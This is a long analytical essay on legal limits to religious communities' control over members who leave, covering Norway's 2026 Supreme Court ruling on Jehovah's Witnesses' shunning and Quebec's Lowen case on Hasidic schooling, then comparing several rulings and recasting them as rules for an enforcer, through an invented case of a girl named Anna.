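Witnesses do not shun relatives who were never baptized, or members who stop attending without resigning. People who lose their faith can therefore stay in contact with their families by remaining members in name. This makes the rule less harsh in practice, but it also means that people are shunned for the act of leaving, which the law is supposed to protect.

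### From a former member's letter to the Supreme Court

Rolf Furuli, a former Witness, wrote to the Ministry of Children and Families in 2021, soon after the Witnesses claimed that year's grant. He accused them of misrepresenting how they treated former members. He wrote that a grandfather who saw an expelled grandchild's number come up on his phone was not allowed to answer.

The ministry passed the letter to the county governor, who refused the grant in January 2022. The governor found that shunning pressured members to stay and that expelling baptised minors was "negative social control", a Norwegian term for systematic pressure to make people follow the norms of a family or group. The ministry upheld the refusal that September, but only on the ground concerning minors. In December the county governor withdrew the Witnesses' registration on both grounds. Later refusals brought the total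 to five years of grants, worth about NOK 80–90 million at the rate the Witnesses gave. Of the 724 communities registered under the new Act in 2021, only the Witnesses had lost their registration.

The Oslo District Court ruled for the state in March 2024. It held that shunning violated children's rights, especially their right to resign freely, but did not decide whether it also violated adults' rights. The Court of Appeal heard 28 witnesses and reversed the ruling a year later. It ordered the state to pay NOK 8.5 million in legal costs, and the state appealed.

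Norway's Supreme Court had already reviewed one expulsion from the Witnesses in *Decision on exclusion from Jehovah's Witnesses is not set aside* (2022). A congregation had expelled a woman for sexual immorality after another member performed a sexual act on her while she was asleep. The justices agreed to hear her case because the expulsion greatly affected her welfare, a reason that did not persuade Canada's Supreme Court in *Wall*. But they considered only whether the congregation had followed basic standards of procedure and had its facts materially right, and they ruled in its favor. In the 2026 case, the state objected to the practice as a whole rather than to a particular expulsion.

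### Children: a serious risk with little evidence

Justice Therese Steen, who wrote the majority opinion, took "children's rights" to mean chiefly those in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects children from mental violence. The UN committee that monitors the convention defines mental violence to include rejecting, isolating and ignoring a child. The state had a weaker legal basis for relying on negative social control, because no Norwegian law forbids it. A government-appointed committee had recently advised against a ban because it saw no way to draw a clear legal line between such control and ordinary parental authority. The explanatory notes to the Act mention negative social control alongside forced marriage and genital mutilation, so Steen reasoned that the control had to be similarly serious before the state could refuse a grant.

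She accepted that a child might find it humiliating to answer to the elders about something intimate, often with parents in the room. Guidelines from 2024 had made the process gentler, and she did not think it amounted to mental violence. An expelled child could lose friends and most contact with grandparents, but would still live with the family. The Witnesses run no schools of their own, so the child would also meet other people at school.

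The state's main difficulty was a lack of cases. At the time of the first refusal, the Witnesses had told the ministry of one expelled seventeen-year-old, and the courts learned nothing more about that expulsion. The state brought the Supreme Court no new evidence about how minors were faring. Steen left open the possibility that shunning could violate an individual child's rights, and said her general conclusion could change if someone documented expulsions of minors on a certain scale.

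The number of expulsions is a poor measure of pressure, though, because if the threat always worked, no one would be expelled. The Court of Appeal had hardly any doubt that the prospect of expulsion could have a strong disciplinary effect on teenagers. But it called this a general assumption, because the state's expert witnesses could say little about baptised minors. The state could have systematically asked former members baptised in their teens what had kept them in or driven them out. Instead, it relied on what seemed likely, as Wisconsin had done in *Yoder*.

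### Free to resign, and free from undue pressure

Section 2 of the Act says members must always be able to resign in writing. All five justices agreed that the Witnesses met this requirement, since a member can resign by letter without giving a reason.

The harder question arose under Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to change one's religion. A member may be free to resign at any time but face so much pressure to stay that the right is worth little. The European Court of Human Rights had never said how much pressure is too much, so the justices borrowed a test from its cases about winning converts. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European court saw nothing improper in a Jehovah's Witness preaching from door to door. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), it objected to military officers using their rank to press their faith on subordinates. The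 Norwegian majority and minority both reasoned that if Article 9 protects people from undue pressure to join a religion, it must also protect them from undue pressure to stay. They agreed that only serious pressure would count as undue, but disagreed about whether shunning met that standard.

### The majority: indirect pressure from a known doctrine

Steen acknowledged that shunning can put clear psychological pressure on a member not to resign. But the officers in *Larissis* had applied pressure directly, while nobody threatens a Witness who is thinking of leaving. The pressure comes from what other members will do afterwards, and adults are normally free to stop seeing someone. She thought the threshold for finding such pressure undue was high.

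She also weighed the freedom of members who stay. If the state withheld money until Witnesses kept in touch with former members, it would press them to act against their reading of the Bible. A religious community is also free to set its own doctrine. Steen cited a 2003 decision in which the European Court rejected a complaint by Macedonian parents whose adult children had joined a monastic order that forbade contact with them. That court considered contact between parents and adult children a private matter.

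The Supreme Court of Norway's English summary, *Decisions to deny Jehovah's Witnesses state funding and registration were invalid* (2026), gives the majority's main reasons. Members know when they join that shunning is part of the Witnesses' doctrine. It involves no direct pressure, coercion or threats, and it does not apply within the household. Steen added that former members may still attend meetings, and that Witnesses go to ordinary schools and workplaces. With only about 12,000 members nationwide, they do not dominate any neighbourhood where a former member would have to live.

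Steen's weakest argument concerned proof. She observed that nobody had presented systematic evidence that shunning stops people from resigning, and that most of those who testified about its effects had resigned anyway. But people who stay because they fear losing their families have a strong reason not to testify against the church. The Court of Appeal, which had heard the witnesses in person, found that some members do stay because of this fear. Steen mentioned the finding but gave it little weight. She could fairly answer that it did not show how many people were affected, and that pressure can deter someone from resigning without being undue.

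### The minority: a binding rule meant to be felt

Justice Thomas Poulsen, joined by Justice Aage Thor Falkanger, answered the argument about the members who stay. In his view, the question was how far the organisation could make Witnesses stop seeing former members, not whether the state could make Witnesses see them. If Witnesses shunned former members purely from personal conviction, he wrote, it would be hard to say that the organisation was unduly pressuring anyone. But he found that shunning was a binding rule, because Witnesses who broke it risked penalties and, at worst, expulsion.

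Poulsen's distinction exposes a gap in Brian Barry's view that the state should not interfere when someone loses friends by leaving a group. A mother who stops calling her son because she might lose her own place in the congregation is not choosing entirely freely, although she may also sincerely believe that God requires it. A court would struggle to tell these motives apart, and Poulsen did not explain how it should.

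He also thought it important that the loss was deliberate. Witness publications explain that losing family and friends may bring a wrongdoer to his senses and back to the congregation. The explanatory notes to the Act list punishing people who leave as an example of a violation. The two opinions relied partly on different books. Poulsen quoted one from 2008, which warns that even saying hello to an expelled person could lead to a conversation and perhaps a friendship. Steen thought its milder 2018 successor was a better guide to current practice. Poulsen replied that the Witnesses had not claimed at the hearing that the older instructions were out of date.

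The justices also required different kinds of proof. Steen wanted evidence of actual effects, since the practice had existed for decades. Poulsen thought a real and immediate risk was enough, because the state must protect people's rights before anyone violates them, and section 6 covers mere encouragement.

Poulsen was most confident about minors. A fifteen-year-old who resigns still lives at home, but religious activities fill much of the family's free time, and contact shrinks further once the child moves out. He had considerable doubt about adults, but decided that they too faced undue pressure, because those with close relatives in the church had to give up nearly all contact with them to change their religion. He considered the loss of registration a limited penalty, since the Witnesses could continue to worship, own property and hold religious weddings.

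But he agreed that the refusal of the 2021 grant was invalid. The ministry had based that refusal only on harm to children, and he did not think a court could substitute a reason the ministry had chosen not to consider. The court therefore ruled against the state unanimously on that grant, and by one vote on the other four grants and the registration.

### Facts that would have changed the result

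Since both opinions applied the same test, different facts could have produced a different result. The majority would have been much more willing to find a violation if elders had threatened people who were about to resign, or if the rule had applied within the household. It would also have had less reason to reject the state's case if the Witnesses had run their own schools or dominated a town. In 2013, an official committee thought that complete social exclusion or serious financial loss could justify refusing a grant, but it advised against writing this condition into law because it would be too hard to define. A Hutterite colony would differ from the Witnesses on several of these points.

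Better evidence alone might have been enough. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2000 that the authorities could not rely on the Witnesses' doctrine alone and had to examine its actual effects. After numerous inquiries across the country, a Berlin court concluded in 2005 that the authorities had proved none of their claims. Norway's government could have made similar inquiries. The German result suggests that they might not have helped, although the German inquiries are more than twenty years old and concerned another country.

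The minority would have had little basis for its position if the Witnesses had left contact with former members to each member's conscience. A spokesperson told a newspaper in 2024 that members could already decide for themselves about relatives, but the Court of Appeal found no such freedom in the texts it reviewed. The Witnesses could write that freedom into their rules and drop the penalties for contact while still teaching that faithful members should keep their distance. Former members might not notice much difference at first, but a parent who wanted to call a child who had left would no longer risk being penalized by the congregation.

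### How much did a fifteen-year-old know?

The argument that members know about shunning when they join is strongest for adult converts, who have friends and relatives outside the church and can compare life inside it with life outside. Steen applied it to teenagers as well. Norwegian law lets people choose their religion at fifteen. Candidates for baptism study the doctrine at length, elders interview them to check that they are mature enough, and nobody had argued that their decisions were uninformed.

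The Court of Appeal found that people who grow up among Witnesses but decline baptism keep normal contact with their families. This real alternative to baptism makes the majority's argument stronger than the similar argument about consent in *Hofer*.

The Court of Appeal doubted, however, that a fifteen-year-old who knows the rule fully understands its consequences, because someone with strong convictions can hardly imagine wanting to leave. It still held that young people must be free to accept those consequences, since the law treats them as mature enough to join. Yet the law also lets them leave at the same age, which implies that some are expected to change their minds. Poulsen gave little weight to their earlier knowledge of the rule, arguing that people give up many freedoms when they join a religious community and regain them by resigning.

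The argument is weaker still for younger children. A newspaper reported in 2015 that the Witnesses had baptised two children, aged eleven and thirteen. Until a child turns fifteen, the law leaves the final decision to the parents. Parents are usually present even when the elders interview older teenagers, so it is hard to tell conviction from a wish to please the parents, as it was with Frieda Yoder.

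Advance notice cannot by itself justify a penalty either. A church that announced it would beat anyone who left could not defend the beating by pointing to the announcement. Notice helps the Witnesses' case only if a community may ask its members to accept shunning in the first place, and the justices disagreed about whether it may.

### Public money and the reactions to the ruling

Nobody asked the Court to ban shunning, so Witnesses could have continued to avoid former members even if the state had won. Former members would have been no better off unless the loss of money and status persuaded the organisation to change, which seems unlikely because Witnesses believe the practice can bring people back to salvation. When the government proposed the Act, it warned that strict conditions might lead communities to give up their grants and look for money elsewhere. The state could still object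 to paying for shunning, whether or not refusing the grant would end it. But section 6 also allowed the state to reduce the grant, which would have fitted the uncertain evidence better than refusing all of it.

The majority held that the state had not proved its case, and Steen expressly left room for violations in individual cases. The Witnesses therefore went too far in saying that the Court had found their practices "fully in harmony with Norwegian and international law" (reported in Peoples Gazette, *Supreme Court rules in favour of Jehovah's Witnesses*, 2026). So did Human Rights Without Frontiers, a group that had filed a brief in the case, when it announced that the Court had dismissed "all accusations" (HRWF, *NORWAY*, 2026). Introvigne (2026), who also welcomed the result, is closer to the judgment in saying that the state cannot intervene over "psychological violence" or "negative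 social control" without clear proof of harm.

The majority also did not decide whether Norway had violated the Witnesses' religious freedom, because the refusals already failed under section 6. The state has continued to enforce the Act against others. In September 2026, the county governor was again considering whether another congregation, Samfundet, was breaking it, according to Dagen's *Etter årelang tvist med staten, kan Samfundet igjen bli fratatt statsstøtte* (2026). In 2025, Samfundet had won a complaint against an earlier loss of its grant.

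## Lowen v. Quebec (2020): whether schooling can take away the ability to leave

Norway's Jehovah's Witnesses send their children to ordinary schools, so young people who leave the faith speak Norwegian and have had the same lessons as everyone else. Yochonon Lowen and Clara Wasserstein, a married couple, had no school diploma and spoke no French when they left the Tash, a Hasidic community near Montreal, in 2010. They asked Quebec's Superior Court to declare the Tash schools illegal and to declare that the province had broken the law by tolerating them. In December 2020 the court refused, mainly because Quebec had changed its laws in the meantime.

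### What the Tash schools taught

Hasidic Jews belong to a strictly Orthodox movement that began in eighteenth-century Eastern Europe. Each community follows a spiritual leader called a rebbe. One of these communities, the Tash, settled in Boisbriand, about 30 kilometres north of Montreal, in the early 1960s. By 2020 it numbered about 700 families.

The couple described their schooling in their statement of claim, *Demande introductive d'instance en jugement déclaratoire* (2016). Lowen arrived from Britain at ten and attended two yeshivas, schools for the study of religious texts, until he was sixteen. He studied the Talmud, the main collection of Jewish law and commentary, from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., six days a week. He had fewer than six hours a week of basic mathematics and English, and no French, history, geography or science.

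Wasserstein, who had come from New York State as a baby, had six to ten hours of secular lessons a week, including some French, until she was thirteen. The community's authorities then decided that she knew enough and should spend her afternoons helping her mother. For her last four years at school she had only religious classes in Yiddish.

Quebec's compulsory curriculum required at least 25 hours of secular teaching a week, including nine in French or English and seven in mathematics. Even in her best years, Wasserstein received at most two-fifths of that.

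The yeshivas were demanding in religious study. According to CBC's *Why an ex-Hasidic Jew is taking on the Quebec government over education* (2017), Lowen was at the top of his class and could read ancient Aramaic and recite long passages of the Talmud, but he says he could barely add or subtract. His education came much closer than an Amish one to what Feinberg feared in writing about an open future, because it prepared him for only one kind of life.

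The claim also lists rules the community's founder set for teachers. Pupils could not use the public library or read newspapers, even at home, and teachers could not discuss television or women's liberation. The couple said the rules still applied in 2016, but they relied on a doctoral thesis from 1996, which is weak evidence of what teachers were doing twenty years later.

### What the province knew and what the couple asked for

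The Tash boys' schools had never held the permit that Quebec requires of private schools. In 1991 officials counted about forty schools operating without one, with perhaps 2,000 pupils. The education minister discussed the problem in the legislature the next year. In 2009 another minister gave five Hasidic schools five years to adopt the compulsory curriculum. At least two had not done so in 2014.

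The province had made the couple's main argument in an earlier lawsuit against a boys' school of the Satmar, another Hasidic group. The province's lawyers accepted that full-time attendance at a school that ignores the curriculum infringes the pupils' rights. A judge ruled in 2011 that the school was operating illegally, but the province settled the case in 2014 and the school stayed open.

In November 2014 Lowen threatened to sue two of his old schools for $1.25 million. That demand went no further, according to the Canadian Jewish News report *Ex-Chassid’s unprecedented case against Quebec gov’t to go ahead*. In May 2016 he and Wasserstein sued the province, a local school board, six Tash organisations and the rabbi who headed the community. They sought no money, only a declaratory judgment, in which a court states the parties' legal position. They wanted the court to declare that the schools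 were violating Quebec's education and language laws and its charter of rights, and that the authorities were violating the same laws by tolerating them.

The plaintiffs expected the defendants to raise religious freedom, so they cited *S.L. v. Commission scolaire des Chênes* (2012), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that exposing children to various religions does not in itself infringe their freedom of religion or that of their parents. Chief Judge Lively had taken much the same position in *Mozert*, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *Mahmoud*. A Canadian community that objects to part of a curriculum therefore has a harder case to make than an American one.

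The province and the Tash organisations tried to have the case dismissed at the start. In May 2017 the court held that the couple could sue in the public interest and let the case go ahead, removing only the school board.

### The law changes before the trial

Quebec's legislature passed Bill 144 in 2017. It gave officials stronger powers to ensure that every child from six to sixteen was in a legal school or approved home education, and inspectors could enter private homes. Changes to the youth protection law the same year let child-welfare officers step in when a child's education was at risk. The Government of Quebec's *Règlement sur l’enseignement à la maison* (2018), a regulation on home education, took effect that July. Amendments a year later tightened the teaching requirements and added provincial exams.

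Home education under an arrangement from the 2014 Satmar settlement had become the usual way for Hasidic families to comply. Children attend a religious school by day, and their parents teach them the provincial curriculum at home under a school board's supervision. Religion Watch (2016) reported that two Hasidic communities had begun homeschooling more than 600 children that September, in a province that had never had more than 1,300 homeschooled pupils. By the time of the trial, the province had nearly 6,000. Almost half were Hasidic, including 838 from the Tash community.

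The trial lasted nine days in February 2020. The CJN's *Hasidim are obeying Quebec education law today* describes the closing arguments. The province's lawyer, Eric Cantin, went through Bill 144 article by article to show that officials could now enforce the law. David Banon, for the Tash, argued that the couple had not shown that any child was being denied the compulsory subjects. He said the community had "collaborated enthusiastically" with officials since 2018, although the two sides still disagreed about sex education and parts of science. Witnesses from the education ministry and the supervising school board called the children's progress satisfactory. The president of a Jewish homeschooling association said that studying the Talmud sharpens children's memory and analytical skills.

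Bruce Johnston, the couple's lawyer, replied that Tash boys still spent from early morning until evening in religious schools that taught in Yiddish. They then went home to parents who often had little secular education and had several children to teach. If the boys kept the same hours as Lowen had, they spent 66 hours a week at the yeshiva, and a full 25-hour curriculum would have brought their week to 91 hours. Parents can teach one child faster than a teacher can teach a class, but many Tash parents would have been teaching subjects they had never studied.

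The court also heard about boys who had been at school much more recently than Lowen. According to The Forward's *Quebec court rejects ex-Hasidic couple's suit over lack of secular education*, a child-welfare officer testified about "educational neglect". Top Class Actions' *Ex-Hasidic Couple Takes Quebec Government to Court Over Inadequate Education* reports that 280 of 320 boys assessed in 2014–15 were weak in English and mathematics. Those results predate the reforms, so they show how large the problem was but not whether home education had solved it. Provincial exams would have been a better test than officials' impressions, but the exam requirement was only seven months old.

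### Why the court refused

Justice Martin Castonguay dismissed the case on December 3, 2020. Global News' *Ex-Hasidic couple lose case against Quebec government over inadequate religious education* reports that he expressed "profound sympathy" for the couple but held that declaratory judgments are for "real and current" problems, not for taking sides in political controversies. In his view, the new laws and the homeschooling arrangement had dealt with the earlier failures. He did not blame the education department for those failures, because it had followed the laws in force at the time. A former employee had testified that the department knew about the boys' schooling for decades but had little power to investigate.

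The couple's law firm emphasises other parts of the judgment. According to TJL's *Illegal hasidic schools*, Castonguay accepted that the couple, like all Tash children of their time, had not received the education they were legally entitled to. He also criticised the community's leaders for resisting the government's efforts. He recognised that Hasidic children still attended religious schools full time but did not conclude that those schools were illegal. The couple did not appeal, and the firm described the closer supervision of the children since 2017 as a victory.

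Castonguay had good reason to think that a declaration about the schools of 1990 would do little for a child in 2020. But the couple had also asked whether the schools were legal at the time of the trial, and Johnston said that at least two had no permit. The judge's answer on that point seems to depend on treating the pupils as homeschooled children who spend most of the day in a religious institution. This may be correct in law, but it doesn't show much about what they learn.

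The requirement that the problem be current is also particularly hard on claimants like these. A ten-year-old who has never heard of geography does not know to complain about missing it. Lowen left school in 1994, left the community in 2010 and got his judgment in 2020. By then, the schools he could describe from experience had changed. A claim for damages would have avoided this difficulty because it concerns past harm, but the long delay might have defeated it for other reasons.

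### Adults describing their own childhood

In the American school cases, parents and the state argued over what was good for children who said little or nothing in court. Frieda Yoder gave a few short answers in front of her minister. Lowen and Wasserstein were in their forties and no longer depended on their parents or the community, so they could speak freely about how their education had affected them. According to Global News, Lowen testified that when he left, he did not know the words "science" and "geography" and had never talked to a woman who wasn't a relative. Both plaintiffs told the court that they had struggled to find work and depended on welfare.

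Wisconsin had offered no evidence of this kind in *Yoder*. Justice White assumed that some Amish children would leave, and Chief Justice Burger wanted proof that they would suffer for it. The couple's experience shows that Burger's confidence about how people fare after leaving cannot be extended to every religious community, though it does not show that *Yoder* was wrong, since the Amish children had eight years of ordinary schooling.

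Two people are a small sample, though, and former members who were doing well had no reason to join the lawsuit. The couple's poverty may also have had other causes, such as supporting four children and losing the community's help. Their case is good evidence that poor schooling makes leaving much harder. But they did leave, and people who stay because they lack French or a diploma are unlikely to testify, so the case doesn't show how often poor schooling prevents people from leaving.

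### Why a bare freedom to leave may not be enough

No law had kept Lowen in the community. Chandran Kukathas holds that a member's freedom to leave is the main protection a liberal state has to secure. The legal philosopher Leslie Green disagrees. He argues in *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994) that minority groups contain minorities of their own, such as dissenters, who keep their rights against the group as well as against the state. Leaving the religion or culture one grew up in is risky and disorienting, so staying does not prove that people accept how the group treats them.

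Green compares groups with states in *Rights of Exit* (1998). Churches and families impose rules that would be plainly unjust if a government imposed them, and critics may hear that they should "love it or leave it". In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates argues similarly that someone who was free to leave Athens and stayed has agreed to obey its laws. But few people today would let a government persecute its citizens merely because they could emigrate. Kukathas had answered that people may freely take on large risks. Green thinks this misses the point, which is whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members need no other rights.

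Lowen and Wasserstein did not have to cross a border, and they could claim welfare, but otherwise they were in much the same position as new immigrants. They had a language to learn and no qualifications that an employer would recognise.

Green's argument also implies that making it easier to leave would not be enough, because members have claims while they stay. He cites *Thomas v. Norris* (1992), in which a court in British Columbia awarded damages to a Coast Salish man whom others had seized and initiated into a ceremonial dance against his will. It would be no defence that he could have moved away. Similarly, a Tash boy who will stay all his life still has some claim to learn French, which he will need to see a doctor or sign a lease.

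The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argues that women often have the most reason to leave a strict community and the least ability to do so. *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) gives three causes: many groups educate girls less than boys, marry them early and bring them up to think of themselves as subordinate. Some women cannot seriously consider leaving because they would lose everything they value. Being unable to leave also weakens their position inside the group, since leaders have less reason to listen to people who cannot credibly threaten to go. Okin concludes that on liberal premises the right to leave must override any right of the group.

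The Tash fit only part of this account. Girls received more secular teaching than boys, and the president of the homeschooling association testified that this was still the case. By lesson hours alone, Wasserstein was better prepared to leave than her husband. But the community ended her secular lessons so that she could help at home, and she married as a teenager. These are two of the pressures Okin describes, and a school inspector would not have found either by counting lesson hours.

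### Could the conditions for leaving remake the group?

Okin's position gives the state a reason to change much of how a community lives. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, objects that little of the community's way of life may survive. If the state trains every child to choose independently how to live, and rewrites property and inheritance rules so that anyone can afford to leave, people who want to stay lose something valuable for the sake of those who go. She cites the political theorist Jacob Levy, who says that a culture cannot really be a culture if people give up nothing by leaving it.

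Ben-Porath would limit state intervention to protecting basic rights, for example against abuse or forced marriage. For everyone else who leaves, she proposes "entrance paths" into the wider society, aimed at adults and older teenagers. Community colleges could seek out former members, and the state could support the organisations that former members run. After *Yoder*, Wisconsin could have set up a fund to educate adults who had left school early, including the Amish.

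Ben-Porath also thinks the public should pay. Another theorist, Jeff Spinner-Halev, had suggested that Hutterite colonies set aside a few thousand dollars for each person who leaves. She replies that the colony is already losing a member, while the wider society gains one and is the side that values free choice.

Her proposal works better for money than for schooling. An adult has to know that classes exist before signing up for them, and Lowen was in his thirties with a family when he had to start learning French. Most of the lessons he had missed were in subjects like arithmetic, which do not teach a boy to think independently or to doubt the Talmud.

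Still, a state can't teach useful skills without some effect on belief. A boy who reads French can read a newspaper, and the founder's ban on newspapers suggests that he understood this. Green distinguishes cultural survival from cultural security. Protecting a culture's security means protecting it from unfair pressure to adopt the majority's practices, not guaranteeing that it survives. If a community loses members only because they can read the local language, it is hard to call the pressure unfair. But Quebec's compulsory curriculum also included ethics and religious culture, and a community has a much better argument against such a course than against French or mathematics.

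The choice between exit rights and intervention can also make the state look like a bystander. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars see only these two options because they overlook how the state itself helps make members of a group vulnerable. In Quebec, for example, officials knew for decades that the boys were not receiving the required education, and leaving the schools alone did not make the province neutral between the boys and their community.

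### What a school can supply

These writers disagree about how much the state should do, but their arguments suggest four conditions for a usable right to leave. A person needs to know that other ways of life exist, have skills useful outside the community, have somewhere to go, and be able to bear what they would lose by leaving.

| Condition | What schooling can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
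|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of alternatives | History, geography, science and books from outside the community | Contact with people who live differently, including former members |
| Usable skills | The majority's language, mathematics and a recognised diploma | Work experience, and adult classes for people who missed school |
| Somewhere to go | Perhaps a few friends or teachers outside the community | Housing, income support and a society willing to accept newcomers |
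| A bearable cost | Better chances of earning a living | Fair rules on property and marriage, and relatives who stay in touch |

Schooling can provide most of the first two conditions but very little of the others. A diploma would not have given an expelled Hutterite a share of the farm, or stopped Jehovah's Witness parents from shunning their child. It might also do little for a woman who already has several children at eighteen or twenty.

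The first two conditions also call for different amounts of intervention. A state can check skills with an exam and leave the rest of the school day to the community. Knowledge of alternatives is harder to test, and the Tash founder's rules on libraries and newspapers kept it out. A government that wanted to interfere as little as possible could begin with the language and mathematics, which also help people who never leave. Those skills take years to learn, and Lowen's experience suggests that lacking them is much harder to make up for in adulthood than lacking money or housing.

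## Comparing the rulings, and using them as rules for an AI controller

The seven disputes arose under different laws in three countries, and each court decided only the part of the problem the parties brought to it. Some cases concerned a child's lessons, while others concerned a colony's land or the loss of a family. The table compares the rulings and shows whether the child or the departing member had a say.

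| Case | Who sued | Whose interest decided it | Test | Remedy | Was the child or leaver heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yoder* (1972) | Wisconsin prosecuted three fathers | The parents' | Strict scrutiny | No punishment for ending school after eighth grade | One child of three, briefly |
| *Mozert* (1987) | Seven families | The school board's | Whether pupils had to act or speak against their religion | None | The children were parties, but no judge considered their views separately |
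| *Mahmoud* (2025) | Parents | The parents' | Threat to the child's religious development, then strict scrutiny | Notice and opt-outs while the case continued | No |
| *Hofer* (1970) | Expelled members | The colony's | The members' agreement and the colony's religious purpose | None | Yes, as plaintiffs |
| *Lakeside* (1992) | The colony | The members facing expulsion | The colony's own rules and natural justice | No eviction without a proper expulsion | Yes, as defendants |
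| Norway (2026) | Jehovah's Witnesses | The community's | Harm to children, or undue pressure to stay | Refusals of grants and registration invalid | Former members testified, but the court learned little about minors |
| *Lowen* (2020) | Two former members | The province's | Whether the problem was still current | None | Yes, as adults |

Being heard did little to help anyone in these cases. The converts from Interlake Colony argued their own case and lost, as did Lowen and Wasserstein. Daniel Hofer Sr. won, but his colony then expelled him again with proper notice. In the American school cases, only Justice Douglas treated a child's answer as decisive, and Frieda Yoder's answer agreed with her father's.

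The burden of proof explains more of these results than any general preference for parents or communities. Wisconsin had to prove that leaving school at fourteen would harm Amish children. Norway had to prove that shunning harmed minors or put undue pressure on adults, and Lowen and Wasserstein had to show that the schools were still failing. All of them lost, and the records contained little evidence about the people most affected. If the other side had borne the burden, the courts might have reached the opposite results on the same records.

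### One girl and seven tests

An invented case shows how the seven tests fit together, although no real court could apply them all. Anna grows up in a colony of 100 people who hold $10 million of property in common. School there stops after the eighth grade. At fifteen she asks to attend the local high school, but her parents refuse on religious grounds, so she keeps working in the colony's kitchen. At eighteen she accepts baptism and signs a promise to claim no property if she leaves. A year later she moves to town to train as a nurse and asks for an equal share, $100,000. The colony refuses, and her family obeys a church rule and stops speaking to her.

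If the state prosecuted Anna's parents when she was fifteen, they could rely on *Yoder*, provided the colony could prove what the Amish had proved. The outcome would depend largely on what the judge thought her education was for. Chief Justice Burger distinguished preparing a child for modern life from preparing one for a separate farming community, and he judged Amish training by the second aim. Training in the kitchen may be enough by that standard, but Anna has already said she wants a different life.

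Burger left open what should happen if a child disagrees with her parents. Justice Stewart went a little further, writing in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that the case did not involve any right of Amish children to attend public high school "if they wish to do so". A court could therefore excuse Anna's parents from a fine and still hold that she may enrol. Douglas would have asked Anna first, and might have let the state override her parents.

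Suppose her parents give in and let Anna attend high school, but object to the biology lessons. Under *Mozert* they would lose, as long as Anna only had to read and discuss the material, and she would get the lessons a nurse needs. Under *Mahmoud* they might be able to withdraw her from them. Her age would help the school's case, because a fifteen-year-old can weigh a lesson better than a five-year-old, but her wish to stay in the class is not among the factors Justice Alito listed.

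At nineteen, Anna would get no share under *Hofer*. Justice Ritchie would say the colony held its land for a religious purpose, and Chief Justice Cartwright would say she had signed the agreement. If she had left the day before her baptism, only Ritchie's reason would have applied. The Hutterite constitution, which the Supreme Court of Canada quoted in *Lakeside*, commits surplus funds to helping "poor, weak and sickly persons who need, ask for and accept this help". Anna could quote that passage, but a judge would probably read it as a statement of religious purpose, not a promise to people who leave.

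*Lakeside* would not help her either, because the right to a hearing protects members who defy the colony and stay, and she left of her own accord. If she had taken an evening course against orders and refused to leave when told to, the colony would have owed her notice and a hearing before it could get a court to remove her. Only the colony's men could then have voted on her case.

A Norwegian court might well find that the shunning put undue pressure on her. The majority relied on Jehovah's Witnesses attending ordinary schools and working among other people, which is not true of Anna's colony. But the state could only withhold money from the colony. Nobody would pay Anna anything or make her mother call. Under *Lowen* she would have a better case than Lowen had, because she is complaining only four years after her request, while children she knows are still in the colony's school. The most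 she could win is a declaration, and she might lose even that if the law changed before the trial.

The rulings conflict most seriously when they apply to the same person. Each court considered one kind of loss and assumed the person had something else to rely on. Burger expected people who left the Amish to find work easily. The *Hofer* majority enforced an agreement between adults without asking how they would live after they left. The Norwegian majority noted that Witnesses meet other people at school and at work. Anna can lose her schooling under *Yoder*, her share under *Hofer* and her family under the Norwegian ruling, and none of the tests requires a court to consider the three losses together. An enforcer that adopted the holdings as separate rules could approve every step and leave her with nothing to rely on.

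The school ruling also affects how much Anna's promise at eighteen should count. In *Hofer*, the court treated the agreement as binding because adults had made it freely. Anna had asked for the schooling that would have given her an alternative, and the colony had refused. That is a good reason to treat her differently from the Interlake converts, who had helped to found their colony, though no judge in these cases had to consider this argument.

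### The holdings as rules

An official or AI system applying these holdings to many communities would need short rules and a list of facts to check.

| Ruling | Rule | Facts the enforcer would need |
|---|---|---|
| *Yoder* | Excuse a child from required schooling if the loss is small and the community replaces it with adequate training. | Hours lost, what the child learns instead, how many people later leave and how they fare |
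| *Mozert* | Do not excuse a child from a lesson that only presents unwelcome ideas. | Whether pupils must declare a belief or do something their religion forbids |
| *Mahmoud* | Let parents withdraw a child from lessons that seriously threaten the faith they teach, unless the school has a compelling reason and no narrower means. | The family's beliefs, the lesson, the child's age and the cost of excusing children |
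| *Hofer* | Enforce an adult's agreement to leave without a share. | Who signed, and what choice they had |
| *Lakeside* | Do not enforce an expulsion without notice of the reasons and a hearing. | The community's rules, the notice and what happened at the meeting |
| Norway | Do not penalise a community for shunning without proof of serious harm or undue pressure. | How many members stay out of fear, what they risk by keeping contact, and how expelled minors fare |
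| *Lowen* | Do not rule on past schooling if new arrangements have corrected the problem. | What current pupils can read, write and calculate |

The rules from *Mozert* and *Mahmoud* contradict each other, so an enforcer would have to choose. It could let parents decide for young children and let older pupils decide for themselves, which would give Anna her biology lessons. That would be a new rule, because neither court gave the child's wishes any weight.

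The *Yoder* rule is too vague to apply without a standard for how much replacement training is enough. Pennsylvania had already tried a plan in which Amish children of high-school age spent three hours a week studying English, mathematics, health and social studies with an Amish teacher, did farm and household work for the rest of the week, and kept a journal of that work. Before the trial, the fathers' lawyer suggested a similar plan to Wisconsin's superintendent of public instruction, who refused because it would not be "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling. Burger later wrote that states could still set reasonable standards for training of this kind.

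An enforcer could make the exemption depend on such a plan. Three hours a week is about an eighth of the 25 that Quebec required, and it would not get Anna into nursing school. But it would keep up her English and mathematics and give her a teacher who might notice that she wanted more. The teacher would belong to the community, so an outside exam would be a useful check.

The rule also depends on how many children will need skills for life outside the community. Burger found no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, but Douglas cited the anthropologist John Hostetler, who had observed a 30 per cent loss in one Pennsylvania church, and another writer who had reported rates of up to 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, six children in a class of twenty would eventually leave, and training that suits only Amish life would leave them unprepared.

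*Lakeside* gives the easiest rule to apply. The enforcer can check whether a letter states the reasons for a proposed expulsion without deciding who is right about the hog feeder or the Bible. The rule is less useful against bias, because everyone on a colony knows the accused. The Norwegian rule needs the evidence that is hardest to get, since people who stay out of fear have good reason not to say so.

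### A single authority over many communities

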